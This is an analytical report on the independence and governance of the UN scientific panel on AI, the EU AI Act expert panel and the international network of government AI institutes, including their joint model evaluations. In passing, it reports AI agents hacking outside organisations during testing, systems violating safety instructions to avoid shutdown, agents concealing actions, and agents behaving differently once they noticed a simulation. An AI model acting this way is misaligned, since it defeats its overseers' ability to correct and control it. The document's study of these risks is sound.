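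The two American members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, kept their seats despite the American vote. Co-chair Maria Ressa is a citizen of both the Philippines and the United States, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*. The UN lists each member under only one country, so a country can have more than two citizens on the Panel despite the limit of two members per nationality.

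### Ukraine's objection to the Russian member

Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative expressed "serious reservations" about him, citing his links with Russian institutions, a management role at a state-owned bank and a potential conflict of interest. The Panel's only Russian member is Andrei Neznamov, whom the United Nations describes as managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank and chair of Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

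The Panel's general answer to such worries is its members' promise not to take instructions. The promise matters, but it does not remove a conflict of interest, because an employee can usually work out what would please an employer without being told.

The July report describes an AI healthcare assistant that was 93 per cent accurate in sorting patients, compared with 85 per cent for "a comparable foreign solution". It doesn't name the product or its country, but it cites a trade-magazine article about an assistant from SberHealth that runs on GigaChat, Sberbank's language model. Nothing shows that Neznamov wrote or suggested the passage, and a colleague may have found the article independently. But readers can't learn from the report that Neznamov, one of its authors, works for the group behind the product, or whether he stayed out of the discussion.

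Other governments made requests of the new members at the February meeting. China asked them to treat help for countries with less AI capacity as a "core issue", and Iran wanted them to listen to developing countries. The July report gives much space to both subjects, but this is weak evidence that pressure shaped it, since several members had worked on these subjects for years.

The British representative urged the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. In June, the co-chairs explained to the Assembly how members sign off a text. But when the report came out on 1 July, the main menu of the Panel's website had no page for rules of procedure or declarations of interest.

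### Members who work for technology companies

Governments argued about their own influence over the Panel but largely agreed that it needed protection from big technology companies. Tony Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that they achieved this, because four of the forty members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
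- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta.
- Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce and also a professor at Stanford.

Other Panel members also have commercial ties. Besides Neznamov at Sberbank, Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer, and Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of Ghamut, an AI services firm. Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski have also co-founded companies. A small firm has less to gain from a UN report than Google does, but its founder may have more personally at stake than a salaried researcher.

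One argument for including industry researchers is that the Panel would otherwise have to judge much of the field from outside. By the Panel's own figures, businesses produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share. Tadesse is also one of the few members who work in Africa. According to Citizen Portal, a UN official told reporters that the Panel would exchange information with private laboratories under safeguards against conflicts of interest.

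This argument is weaker than it appears. None of the four works for OpenAI or Anthropic, and someone serving in a personal capacity presumably can't hand over an employer's confidential test results. The Panel gains their general expertise, but it could also get that by consulting them.

Civil society groups wanted a stricter rule. CADE's *Global Digital Justice Forum urges rights-based, independent and inclusive design* reports that several of the Forum's members, including IT for Change and APC, asked the UN to exclude "industry-backed actors". Read literally, that phrase might also rule out the many academics who receive company grants. The objection to employees is simpler, because they are paid by businesses that regulation would affect. Oweke adds that some of these companies have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. The UN doesn't pay Panel members,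 so an employer that gives someone time for the work is in effect subsidising the Panel.

The July report contains little sign that the four softened it. The Panel warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", and that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. The four also could not outvote the other thirty-six members. They could have more influence inside a working group, where only a handful of members wrote each chapter, but the report doesn't list who served in which group. Publishing those lists would take little effort and answer much of the objection.

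### The other UN commission

A separate UN initiative has made it easier to confuse the Panel with a body run by industry. On the day of the July report, Axios revealed that the ITU, the UN's agency for digital technology, was convening an AI for Good Global Commission. Common Dreams reported that Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda would chair it. Other members named so far included Andy Jassy of Amazon and an Anthropic co-founder. The commission's first meeting was due in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the Global Dialogue ended there.

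The Commission seats executives and politicians alongside other policy leaders. The Assembly resolution that established the Panel does not mention the Commission or give it any say in the Panel's reports. The two bodies are connected through Savarese, who works for Benioff's company, and through the ITU, which provides two of the Panel's rapporteurs. But a complaint about technology executives on the Commission is not evidence about the Panel.

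### Donors without amounts

The July report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, and says the Panel could not have done its work without them. The Assembly had told the Secretary-General to rely on "existing resources", which were evidently not enough.

A week later, five researchers at the AI Policy Lab of Umeå University in Sweden published the most detailed criticism of the Panel so far, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the list of donors gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from in-kind support. They also find it awkward that a body concerned about the concentration of AI in rich countries and firms relies on three rich governments and a fund with roots in technology wealth. They stress that none of this is evidence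 of capture.

Part of Spain's contribution was probably in kind, since it offered in February to host the first in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid. All three donor countries have nationals on the Panel. Japan's member, Yutaka Matsuo, chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under the Japanese Cabinet Office, so he advises a government that helps to fund the Panel. The report does not appear to favour any of the three countries. Without their money, the Panel might not have met in person.

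The critics disclosed that Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and that grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation support the lab's work. The editors of Tech Policy Press, which published the article, added that they had received money from the Omidyar Network. These disclosures give more information about the critics' interests than the July report gives about those of the Panel's forty members.

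### The Byline Times allegation and the co-chairs' organisations

The most serious allegation appeared in Byline Times, a British newspaper, on 25 September 2026. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, Ahmed (2026) alleges that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two AI companies the Panel has assessed. Ahmed also reports that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest after the newspaper's investigation.

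The headline quotes a single word, "conflicts", which does not establish how much the UN conceded. The Panel's rules require members to disclose conflicts, so an official could acknowledge some merely by confirming that members had declared them. Admitting that an undeclared interest had influenced a finding would be far more damaging. The UN does not appear to have published its own account or changed the Panel's rules since. Outsiders would need the members' declarations and the names, dates and amounts of the donations to test the allegation.

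It is also unclear which way such ties would bias the Panel. Someone who had financed Anthropic might prefer mild findings about AI companies, but might also gain from a report that made Anthropic's models look exceptionally powerful.

Four days before Ahmed's article, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published findings unwelcome to OpenAI. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) blames neglect of basic cybersecurity and warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. These findings count against the idea that the Panel protects AI companies in general. They are less useful for judging the independence of the members employed by companies, since none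 of them works for OpenAI, which competes with Google DeepMind and Meta.

The co-chairs' organisations also have a stake in the Panel's subjects. Bengio founded Mila and is co-president and scientific director of his AI safety non-profit, LawZero. Ressa co-founded and runs the news site Rappler. The UN's biographies mention all three organisations but not their funders.

LawZero could attract more grants and attention if governments began to fear losing control of AI. Rappler, like any news publisher, has an interest in what the Panel concludes about AI and journalism, and the July report includes a warning that AI could weaken journalism's finances. Both co-chairs held these posts openly when the other members elected them, and excluding everyone with such an interest would remove many of the best-qualified people. Publishing the three organisations' main funders would still help readers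 check whether any of them also invest in AI companies.

### Whose evidence the Panel used

Tucker and colleagues also argue that the Panel criticises developers for testing their own systems but relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. Their examples are benchmark scores and the estimate of how quickly the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling. These are not the best examples, because the doubling estimate comes from METR, a non-profit evaluator, and many of the benchmark figures come from the research group Epoch AI.

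Other passages support the charge better. The Panel states that AI developers are "reportedly" using AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code. Its only source for this is a blog post by Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, so the Panel has applied one company's figure to the industry.

A box on the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model has a similar weakness. flyingpenguin's *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on a personal blog, criticises the box for basing its claims about Mythos on two Anthropic pages and an article from Mozilla, which took part in Anthropic's early-access programme for selected organisations. The Panel's reference list confirms this. Mozilla's count of 423 security fixes to Firefox in April 2026 deserves more weight than Anthropic's account of its own product, because Mozilla used the model but did not make it, though Mozilla was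 still a partner. The box emphasises finding flaws, but Epoch AI (June 2026), in "Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?", found that the practical gain there was unclear, while the model's ability to exploit flaws had made a real jump. That review probably came too late for the Panel to use.

The members also drew on their own work. The page explaining why language models produce fluent falsehoods follows an article co-written by Panel member Bernhard Schölkopf. The Panel cites the 2026 edition of Bengio's Safety Report at least seven times, including for the "evidence dilemma", one of the July report's central ideas. Specialists can hardly avoid citing their own work, and the Safety Report had far more outside review than the Panel's report did. But governments could mistake the two reports for independent confirmation of each other, even though they share a chair and some of their sources.

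### Whether the report hides disagreement

The Umeå researchers accuse the Panel of smoothing over differences that its mandate requires it to document. They quote it as writing that "no member endorses every point". The Panel actually wrote that "no member is expected to endorse every single point", so some members may well agree with all of it.

The charge is wrong about the economics chapter. The Panel gives forecasts there ranging from a productivity gain of less than 1 per cent over ten years to a tenfold rise in output with a sharp fall in wages. It cites a relative fall of about 15 per cent in employment among young American workers in jobs exposed to AI, but also Danish data that show almost no effect. It also lists seven areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including environmental harm and whether AI would help terrorists make biological weapons.

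The criticism is fairer on loss of control. The Panel describes laboratory cases in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown, and says that reliable methods for keeping control are lacking. It says little about how far researchers disagree over what those experiments imply for systems in ordinary use. It also has no fixed confidence scale like the IPCC's, so a finding supported by many good studies can read much like one supported by a single preprint.

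### How the Panel chose its priorities

Tucker and colleagues argue that the Panel prioritizes advanced AI and catastrophic risk and gives little attention to the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems. In their view, these priorities match the research interests of some of its most prominent members. The July report only partly fits this description. Two of its eight main findings are chiefly about the abilities and control of advanced systems, while the others cover subjects such as market concentration, neglected languages, false information and children's rights.

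The researchers have a stronger case when they ask for an explanation. The Panel says that it focused on some of "the most pressing" opportunities and risks, but not how it decided which those were. Its first published brief was about loss of control, Bengio's best-known concern, which was not among the subjects under discussion in June. The OpenAI incident was a good reason to change the order, and the members had promised to respond to events. If the Panel had published a method for choosing subjects, it could more easily have shown that it would do the same for an incident that harmed, say, welfare claimants.

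The further complaint that the Panel disparages existing law and so encourages governments to improvise is overstated. Tucker and colleagues cite a US order in June 2026 that forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days, but the order came before the report. The Panel also writes that most of the necessary instruments already exist and that the open question is how to apply them.

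In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the Panel's definition of AI is a political choice. The definition refers to machines that "perceive, learn and act" and leaves out the people who design and train them. He thinks governments will copy this omission into their policies. The omission is real, but elsewhere the Panel attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions, in a passage Salvaggio praises. A policymaker who reads beyond the definition should therefore not conclude that nobody is responsible.

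### The five remedies

Tucker and colleagues propose five changes. They assign the first three to the Panel and the last two to governments and the UN Secretariat.

| Remedy | What the July report already contains |
|---|---|
| Publish a method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements | The number of meetings and a statement of "broad consensus", but no threshold for consensus |
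| Publish meeting summaries, submitted evidence and replies to experts' comments | A short account of the process, without these records |
| Show competing views and state how certain each finding is | Competing economic forecasts and a list of gaps, but no scale of confidence |
| Publish members' interests and donors' amounts and conditions, and set up a conflicts committee with recusal rules | Four donors' names and the pledge to take no instructions |
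| Pool the funding and separate the scientific work from the secretariat | Drafters who answer to the Panel on content, inside a secretariat that the UN's digital office coordinates |

The first and third remedies would take little effort, and the Panel could adopt both in its 2027 report. The second needs more care, because detailed records of who argued what might make members from some countries afraid to speak. Summaries without names would be safer. Publishing evidence and replies to reviewers carries less of that risk, but the Panel would first need a regular system of outside review.

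The fourth remedy would do the most to settle the disputes over Neznamov, the company employees and the co-chairs, because all three concern interests that members have had to disclose to the UN but that the public can't see. But someone would still have to decide whether a Meta employee may draft a passage on open-weight models, which Meta produces.

The fifth, pooled funding, would stop any one donor from paying for a particular product. It is the hardest to carry out because it requires governments to give money without choosing its purpose. So far, only three governments appear on the Panel's list of donors.

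## The European Union's scientific panel of independent experts

The European Union's AI Act gives outside scientists a role in enforcing it. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 60 of them to a panel that advises its AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. The panel's advice can help to put a particular company under stricter rules, whereas nothing in the UN Panel's publications or the Safety Report obliges a company to act. The private interests of the EU panel's members therefore bear directly on enforcement. An expert with a stake in one developer could gain from lenient advice about that developer or from harsh advice about a rival.

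### Advice on models and how to test them

One of the panel's tasks under the Act is to advise on which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", according to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold, for reasons such as its number of users. In either case, the developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack.

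The panel also helps develop methods, including benchmarks, for evaluating what models can do. National regulators can ask for its help too, though the AI Office decides whether each request is necessary and proportionate.

The Commission can appoint individual panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf. It must first consider whether this would compromise any panel task the expert already has and, if so, give that task to someone else. Otherwise, a scientist could be testing a model while also advising the panel on whether to issue a warning about it.

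The AI Office has good reason to want outside help. When the Commission gained the power to demand access to advanced models on 2 August 2026, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### How an alert would work

The panel can also send the AI Office a formal warning, called a qualified alert, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure.

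Suppose that several members suspect a new model can break into hospital networks across the EU. Its developer, an imaginary company called Halden, trained it with too little computing power for the presumption of systemic risk to apply. The alert would go through these steps:

1. The members decide to prepare an alert, which they can do without the Commission's permission. They write down the facts and their reasons, and give contact details for Halden.
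2. If they need Halden's own test results, the rapporteur (the member in charge of the task) can ask the AI Office to obtain them. At least a third of the panel, or 20 of the 60 members, must support the request. The AI Office can refuse it.
3. The panel votes on the alert. It needs a simple majority of the members, which is 31 votes.
4. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel, and the AI Office has two weeks to deal with it. If the office asks for more information, the two weeks don't start until it has received it.
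5. The AI Office closes the alert or decides to act. Before acting, it informs the AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can then demand documents from Halden, evaluate the model or ask for changes, and the Commission can designate the model as a systemic risk.
6. If the AI Office acts, the panel's secretariat consults the chair and appoints a rapporteur and two other members to advise on the measures.

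An earlier draft required a larger majority in the third step. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that an alert doesn't automatically lead to a designation, so a high threshold would only keep useful warnings from the Commission (Future of Life Institute, *EU Scientific Panel Feedback*, 2024). The adopted rule therefore seems better, because missing an alert could leave a dangerous model unexamined, which would be worse than the AI Office spending up to two weeks on a mistaken one.

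The second step is the weak point because only a rapporteur can ask for a company's documents, and the Commission decides whether to appoint one. Members who start an alert themselves may therefore have to rely on public evidence, although the most worrying test results are often private.

The Act's scope is also unclear. In October 2026 the Commission was investigating incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape while their developers are still testing them. If it doesn't, an alert about such a model could fail even if the evidence was strong.

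### The rules on membership

The main rules in Regulation 2025/454 are:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Size and term | Up to 60 members, who serve for two years and can be reappointed |
| Nationality | One to three people from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable candidates apply; at least four-fifths of members must come from these 30 countries |
| Independence | No job with an AI provider during the term, and no contract with one that could affect independence |
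| Interests | Members declare their own interests and relevant ones of close family; the secretariat publishes the declarations |
| Pay | Fees for members who carry out tasks that the AI Office has requested; travel expenses for panel business |
| Confidentiality | Members sign a declaration and may not reveal confidential information from their work |
| Selection | The Commission chooses from an open call and keeps a reserve list for replacements |
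| Secretariat | The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's own science service, provide it together |

The independence rule covers providers of any AI system, from small firms to the largest developers. The four employees of American technology companies on the UN Panel could not serve on this one. The rule's wording could allow some harmless contracts, but the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) barred candidates from having any contract with a provider.

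Only current jobs and contracts disqualify a candidate. Someone who left an AI company a week before applying could join the panel but would have to declare the job, because the form in the call covers the past five years. Candidates must list any employment, consultancy, unpaid posts, seats on scientific advisory boards and research support from that period, along with their current investments. Research support includes grants, fellowships and non-monetary help, whether it went to the candidate or to their research institution.

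The call defines a conflict of interest as any interest that might compromise an expert's independence or that others might reasonably think could do so. The Commission publishes the members' declarations of interest, so outsiders can judge whether a member has a conflict. UN Panel members disclose their interests only to the UN.

Under the rule on pay, members receive a fee for tasks they do for the AI Office, but apparently not for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, even if the work takes weeks. Members with secure university salaries can probably afford this unpaid work more easily than those who depend on short-term grants.

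### Who the sixty members are

Applications opened on 16 June 2025 and closed on 14 September. More than 1,000 people applied for the 60 places, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), whose professor Judith Simon was selected. The Commission took eight and a half months after the deadline to announce the members, more than twice as long as the UN took to fill its panel after its own call closed.

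The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists the members by nationality. All 27 EU countries have at least one member, and Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden have the maximum of three. Iceland and Norway have one each. In total, 49 members come from the countries the rule favours, one more than the minimum. The other 11 include two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one Chinese citizen.

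Most of the members work at universities. The rest belong to organisations with links to the public sector, independent research groups or civil society. Ten are affiliated with ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers. Their employers include the universities of Amsterdam, Linköping and Toronto and the CISPA research centre in Germany (ELLIS, 2026). ELLIS describes each of the ten as "representing" a country, although under the regulation, members are appointed in a personal capacity. One member, Mantas Mazeika, works at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group (CAIS, 2026).

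As at the UN, members' nationality is a poor indicator of where they work. At least five members work at British universities, although the UK has left the EU. All five count towards the EU's share because they are citizens of Greece, Ireland, Italy or Spain. One is Haris Mouratidis of the University of Essex, which announced his appointment in *Professor Haris Mouratidis appointed to European Union AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026).

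The regulation sets no limit on members from one institution, and a few research centres have several each. The University of Cambridge's *CFI members EU scientific panel* lists three current and two former members of its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is one of the current members. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems has three researchers on the panel (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *Selected to serve on the EU AI Act Scientific Panel*). These centres have strong records in the field, so their success isn't suspicious, but colleagues may share assumptions that a declaration of interests won't reveal.

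Yoshua Bengio, who is involved in both the Safety Report and the UN Panel, is also a member of the EU panel. This makes it easy to pass knowledge between the three bodies.

### The first six months

The panel's first known contribution to enforcement came after a special meeting on 9 October 2026. Members discussed incidents in which developers had lost control of models, whether humans can still monitor what models do, and the use of AI to improve AI. They then contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

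The Commission has not said publicly which questions came from the panel. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about signs that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That subject was on the agenda on 9 October, so the panel may have suggested the question.

Members met in person for the first time in Brussels on 23 November. They discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and wider social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Commission has not announced any alert from the panel.

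Uuk also describes an open letter from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including claims about computing power and test results. The panel could also help design such checks, since the Commission's call had sought experts in measuring computing power, but carrying them out regularly would take many more staff.

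### The pool of candidates

The panel excludes everyone who works for an AI provider, which rules out many of the people who know most about how the newest models work. The nationality quotas further reduce the number of eligible experts. The Future of Life Institute supported the quotas but pointed out that expertise on the risks of advanced AI is scarce worldwide, and it wanted the remaining places to go to specialists from elsewhere.

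A thousand applications are only a partial answer, because they show that the rules left plenty of willing candidates but not how many could judge the safety of an advanced model. A better answer is that the panel can ask the AI Office to demand a company's documents, so it has less need than the UN Panel to include company researchers to learn about their companies' models. This depends on the AI Office using its powers when the panel asks.

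Companies can still put their views to the Commission through the Advisory Forum, a separate group that also includes academics and civil society. One of its two chairs, Catarina Santos Nunes, works for the Portuguese AI company Starkdata. It seems sensible to keep business representatives in the Forum and out of the scientific panel, because readers of the Forum's advice know that the Forum includes commercial interests.

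### Academics who take industry grants

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) wanted the Commission to go further than a ban on employees. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), the ICCL argued that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. It urged the Commission to eliminate conflicts of interest rather than manage them. It also predicted that AI companies would win court cases against the Commission's decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial, citing a pharmaceuticals case from March 2024.

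The adopted rules meet only part of this demand. They bar employees, but a professor whose laboratory benefits from a company's grant may still be eligible, because the grant is usually a contract with the university. The professor must declare the money, and the secretariat can then exclude the professor from tasks that concern the company. The regulation doesn't specify whether a member with a declared interest may vote on an alert. The panel has to settle that in its rules of procedure, which need the secretariat's agreement.

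ICCL's own evidence suggests that a complete ban on industry support would be difficult. ICCL quotes an American official who said that it was "increasingly rare to encounter a truly neutral academic expert", but assures the Commission that it will easily find enough neutral experts. If the official is right, a complete ban would exclude much of the field, including people whose department once accepted free computing time. A more practical rule would bar members from working or voting on matters involving any company that has funded their own research in the past five years. Members' declarations already contain the information needed to apply this rule.

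ICCL's warning about the courts is still worth taking seriously. The public declarations that help journalists check the panel also help a company's lawyers look for grounds to challenge a decision. The Commission therefore has a strong practical reason to choose its rapporteurs carefully.

### Dependence on the Commission

On paper, the panel is the least independent of the bodies described so far. The Commission chooses its members, assigns them to tasks, and appoints the chair after the panel recommends one. Commission officials staff the secretariat, which examines conflicts of interest. The AI Office decides what happens to the panel's alerts and requests for information.

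Some of this follows from the panel's purpose, which is to help the Commission enforce a law, and the Commission is not one of the companies under scrutiny. Members can also recommend their own chair, start alerts themselves and ask for public hearings. The AI Office must report regularly to the AI Board on the panel's requests for information and how it decided them, so national governments would notice if the Office kept refusing.

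The Commission may sometimes prefer not to act on an alert. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and Uuk reports that the EU has been trying to persuade the United States to join a global agreement on AI. An alert during delicate talks could be unwelcome even if the evidence was good. The Future of Life Institute asked the Commission to publish alerts, without naming the model, and a summary of each decision on whether to act. The adopted regulation requires neither. The AI Office must give the panel its reasons for refusing a request for information, but it can close an alert without giving any. Panel members who disagreed would find it hard to object publicly, because their duty of confidentiality would probably cover most of the evidence.

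## The international network of government AI institutes

The EU's AI Office, which the scientific panel advises, also belongs to a network of ten government bodies that test AI models and compare their methods. The network coordinates its members' work but has no treaty, headquarters or panel of outside experts, because each member supplies its own technical staff.

### From San Francisco to Seoul

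The British and American governments announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. TIME reported that they wanted their own technical capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. Other governments followed, and in May 2024 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced a network of the institutes. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

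The network's members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed the network's founding document in Seoul and looked like possible members. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that the American government named Kenya as the last member instead.

In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) set four priorities: research, joint testing, shared guidance on interpreting tests, and inclusion of countries at all levels of development. The description of each priority begins with "We plan" and contains either "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so the members promised each other very little. At the launch, they also issued a joint statement on risk assessment, and the U.S. Department of Commerce announced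 more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as AI-generated images.

In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflects evolving priorities, since the science of measurement has to keep up with the technology. Politics probably influenced the name as much as science did. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, connect the change to two earlier ones. The British institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security", and the American one had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

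In 2026, the network has mostly produced written guidance. In February, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which lists eight points on which members agreed and five questions they left open. Members agreed that evaluators should state what a test is for, publish enough for others to repeat it, estimate their uncertainty and consider different languages and cultures. Few specialists would dispute any of this. The open questions were harder, and one was whether a test should rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm. It is a little surprising that this was still unsettled, since members had issued their joint statement on risk assessment more than a year earlier.

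Members met again in Seoul in July, alongside a machine-learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document. It advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best, and keeping logs. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also describes papers in which three members took up the open questions:

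- Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, including the tools and settings around a model.
- Canada's argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that could help someone build a weapon or defeat a model's safeguards.
- France's advised evaluators with little time or money to work out first which decision a result could change, and to begin with light tests.

The next guidance will concentrate on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision.

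### New laboratories and borrowed ones

The British institute comes closest to a new state laboratory. It grew out of a taskforce that the government started in 2023 with £100 million. It now has more than 100 technical staff inside the science ministry and houses most of the Safety Report's secretariat there. But Britain also relies on existing institutions. In January 2026 it put the National Physical Laboratory, its long-established measurement institute, in charge of a new Centre for AI Measurement, according to Think Digital Partners' *NPL to lead new centre for AI measurement* (2026). The centre helps businesses and researchers develop tools for checking AI products.

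France linked existing bodies instead. Its institute, INESIA, opened in early 2025 without separate legal status. It brings together the national cybersecurity agency, the computing institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms. The specialists stay with their colleagues and equipment, which saves time and money, but all four bodies have other work to do and other officials to answer to.

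Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute. Some of the research runs through CIFAR, an established organisation that funds academics, so university scientists can contribute without becoming civil servants. Other research takes place at the National Research Council, the government's own laboratories, presumably in part because a grant programme is less suited to testing a new model at a few days' notice.

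Singapore made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had opened in 2022 with S$50 million, its AI institute. South Korea placed its institute in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory. Australia used researchers from Data61, part of its national science agency CSIRO, for one joint test, according to the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Qinghua Lu, the CSIRO scientist who now sits on the UN Panel, contributed to two of the tests.

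The published budgets can't be compared fairly, because they cover different periods and the Singaporean money was for a centre with a wider purpose. The type of host doesn't seem to determine how much a member can do. Singapore's institute, which belongs to a university, has helped to lead every joint test.

### Three institutes test one model

The network's first joint test gives the best evidence on whether government institutes get the same answer when they measure the same thing. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone could download. Their specialists met weekly and wrote down each choice they made. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports these scores on two public benchmarks:

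| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, first result (% correct) | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics, after joint debugging (% correct) | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

In the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same examples, yet their scores differed by 6.5 points. The institutes then shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the text and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they corrected both problems, the largest gap fell to 1.6 points.

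The reading test included questions that the passage could not answer, to see whether the model would invent an answer. The institutes deliberately wrote different instructions for this test. The American institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its prompts. Its score was 9.4 points higher than the British institute's, though neither had made a mistake. If a law had set a pass mark of 80, the same model would have passed the American institute's test and failed the British and Singaporean ones.

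A third benchmark covered fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Yoruba and Swahili, though the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages. Only the American institute ran this test, so it can't be used to check whether the institutes' results agree.

The exercise shows that institutes can find and remove accidental differences if they share their code with each other. It is weaker evidence that their results are right. They looked for errors because the scores differed, so they would have missed an error that all three shared. The institutes thought the mathematics and reading benchmarks were probably too easy for current models, and chose them to practise working together. They discussed registering methods in advance, which would make later agreement more convincing.

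### Ten languages, then agents

A second exercise, in February 2025, examined whether safeguards hold in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick the model. A third model evaluated each answer, and people from the institutes checked its evaluations.

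On average, the human checkers found 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in languages other than English. The automated judge's ratings differed from the human checkers' in more than 5 per cent of cases in six of the ten languages, and in nearly 19 per cent for Japanese. It often marked an answer as acceptable when the answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

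The human checkers also disagreed with each other, which shared code would not settle. When an English answer and its counterpart in another language received different verdicts, more than 80 per cent of the differences came from the answers themselves and the rest came from the checkers. In one case, the model gave similar advice in English and French on defeating copyright protection. The English checker thought it too vague to use, but the French checker thought someone could act on it.

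The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on hacking. In Singapore's part, one agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of tasks and the other in about 23 per cent. Both rates were well below those for chat in the second exercise, although the models and tasks were different. Some agents noticed that they were in a simulation and did the harmful task while warning against it in real life, so a few of the failures may not show how the agents would behave in real use.

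The network learned from one exercise to the next. In the second exercise, the checkers could see the automated verdict before giving their own, and Japan's team pointed out that this might influence them. In the third, the organisers kept the automated verdicts off the main sheet the checkers filled in.

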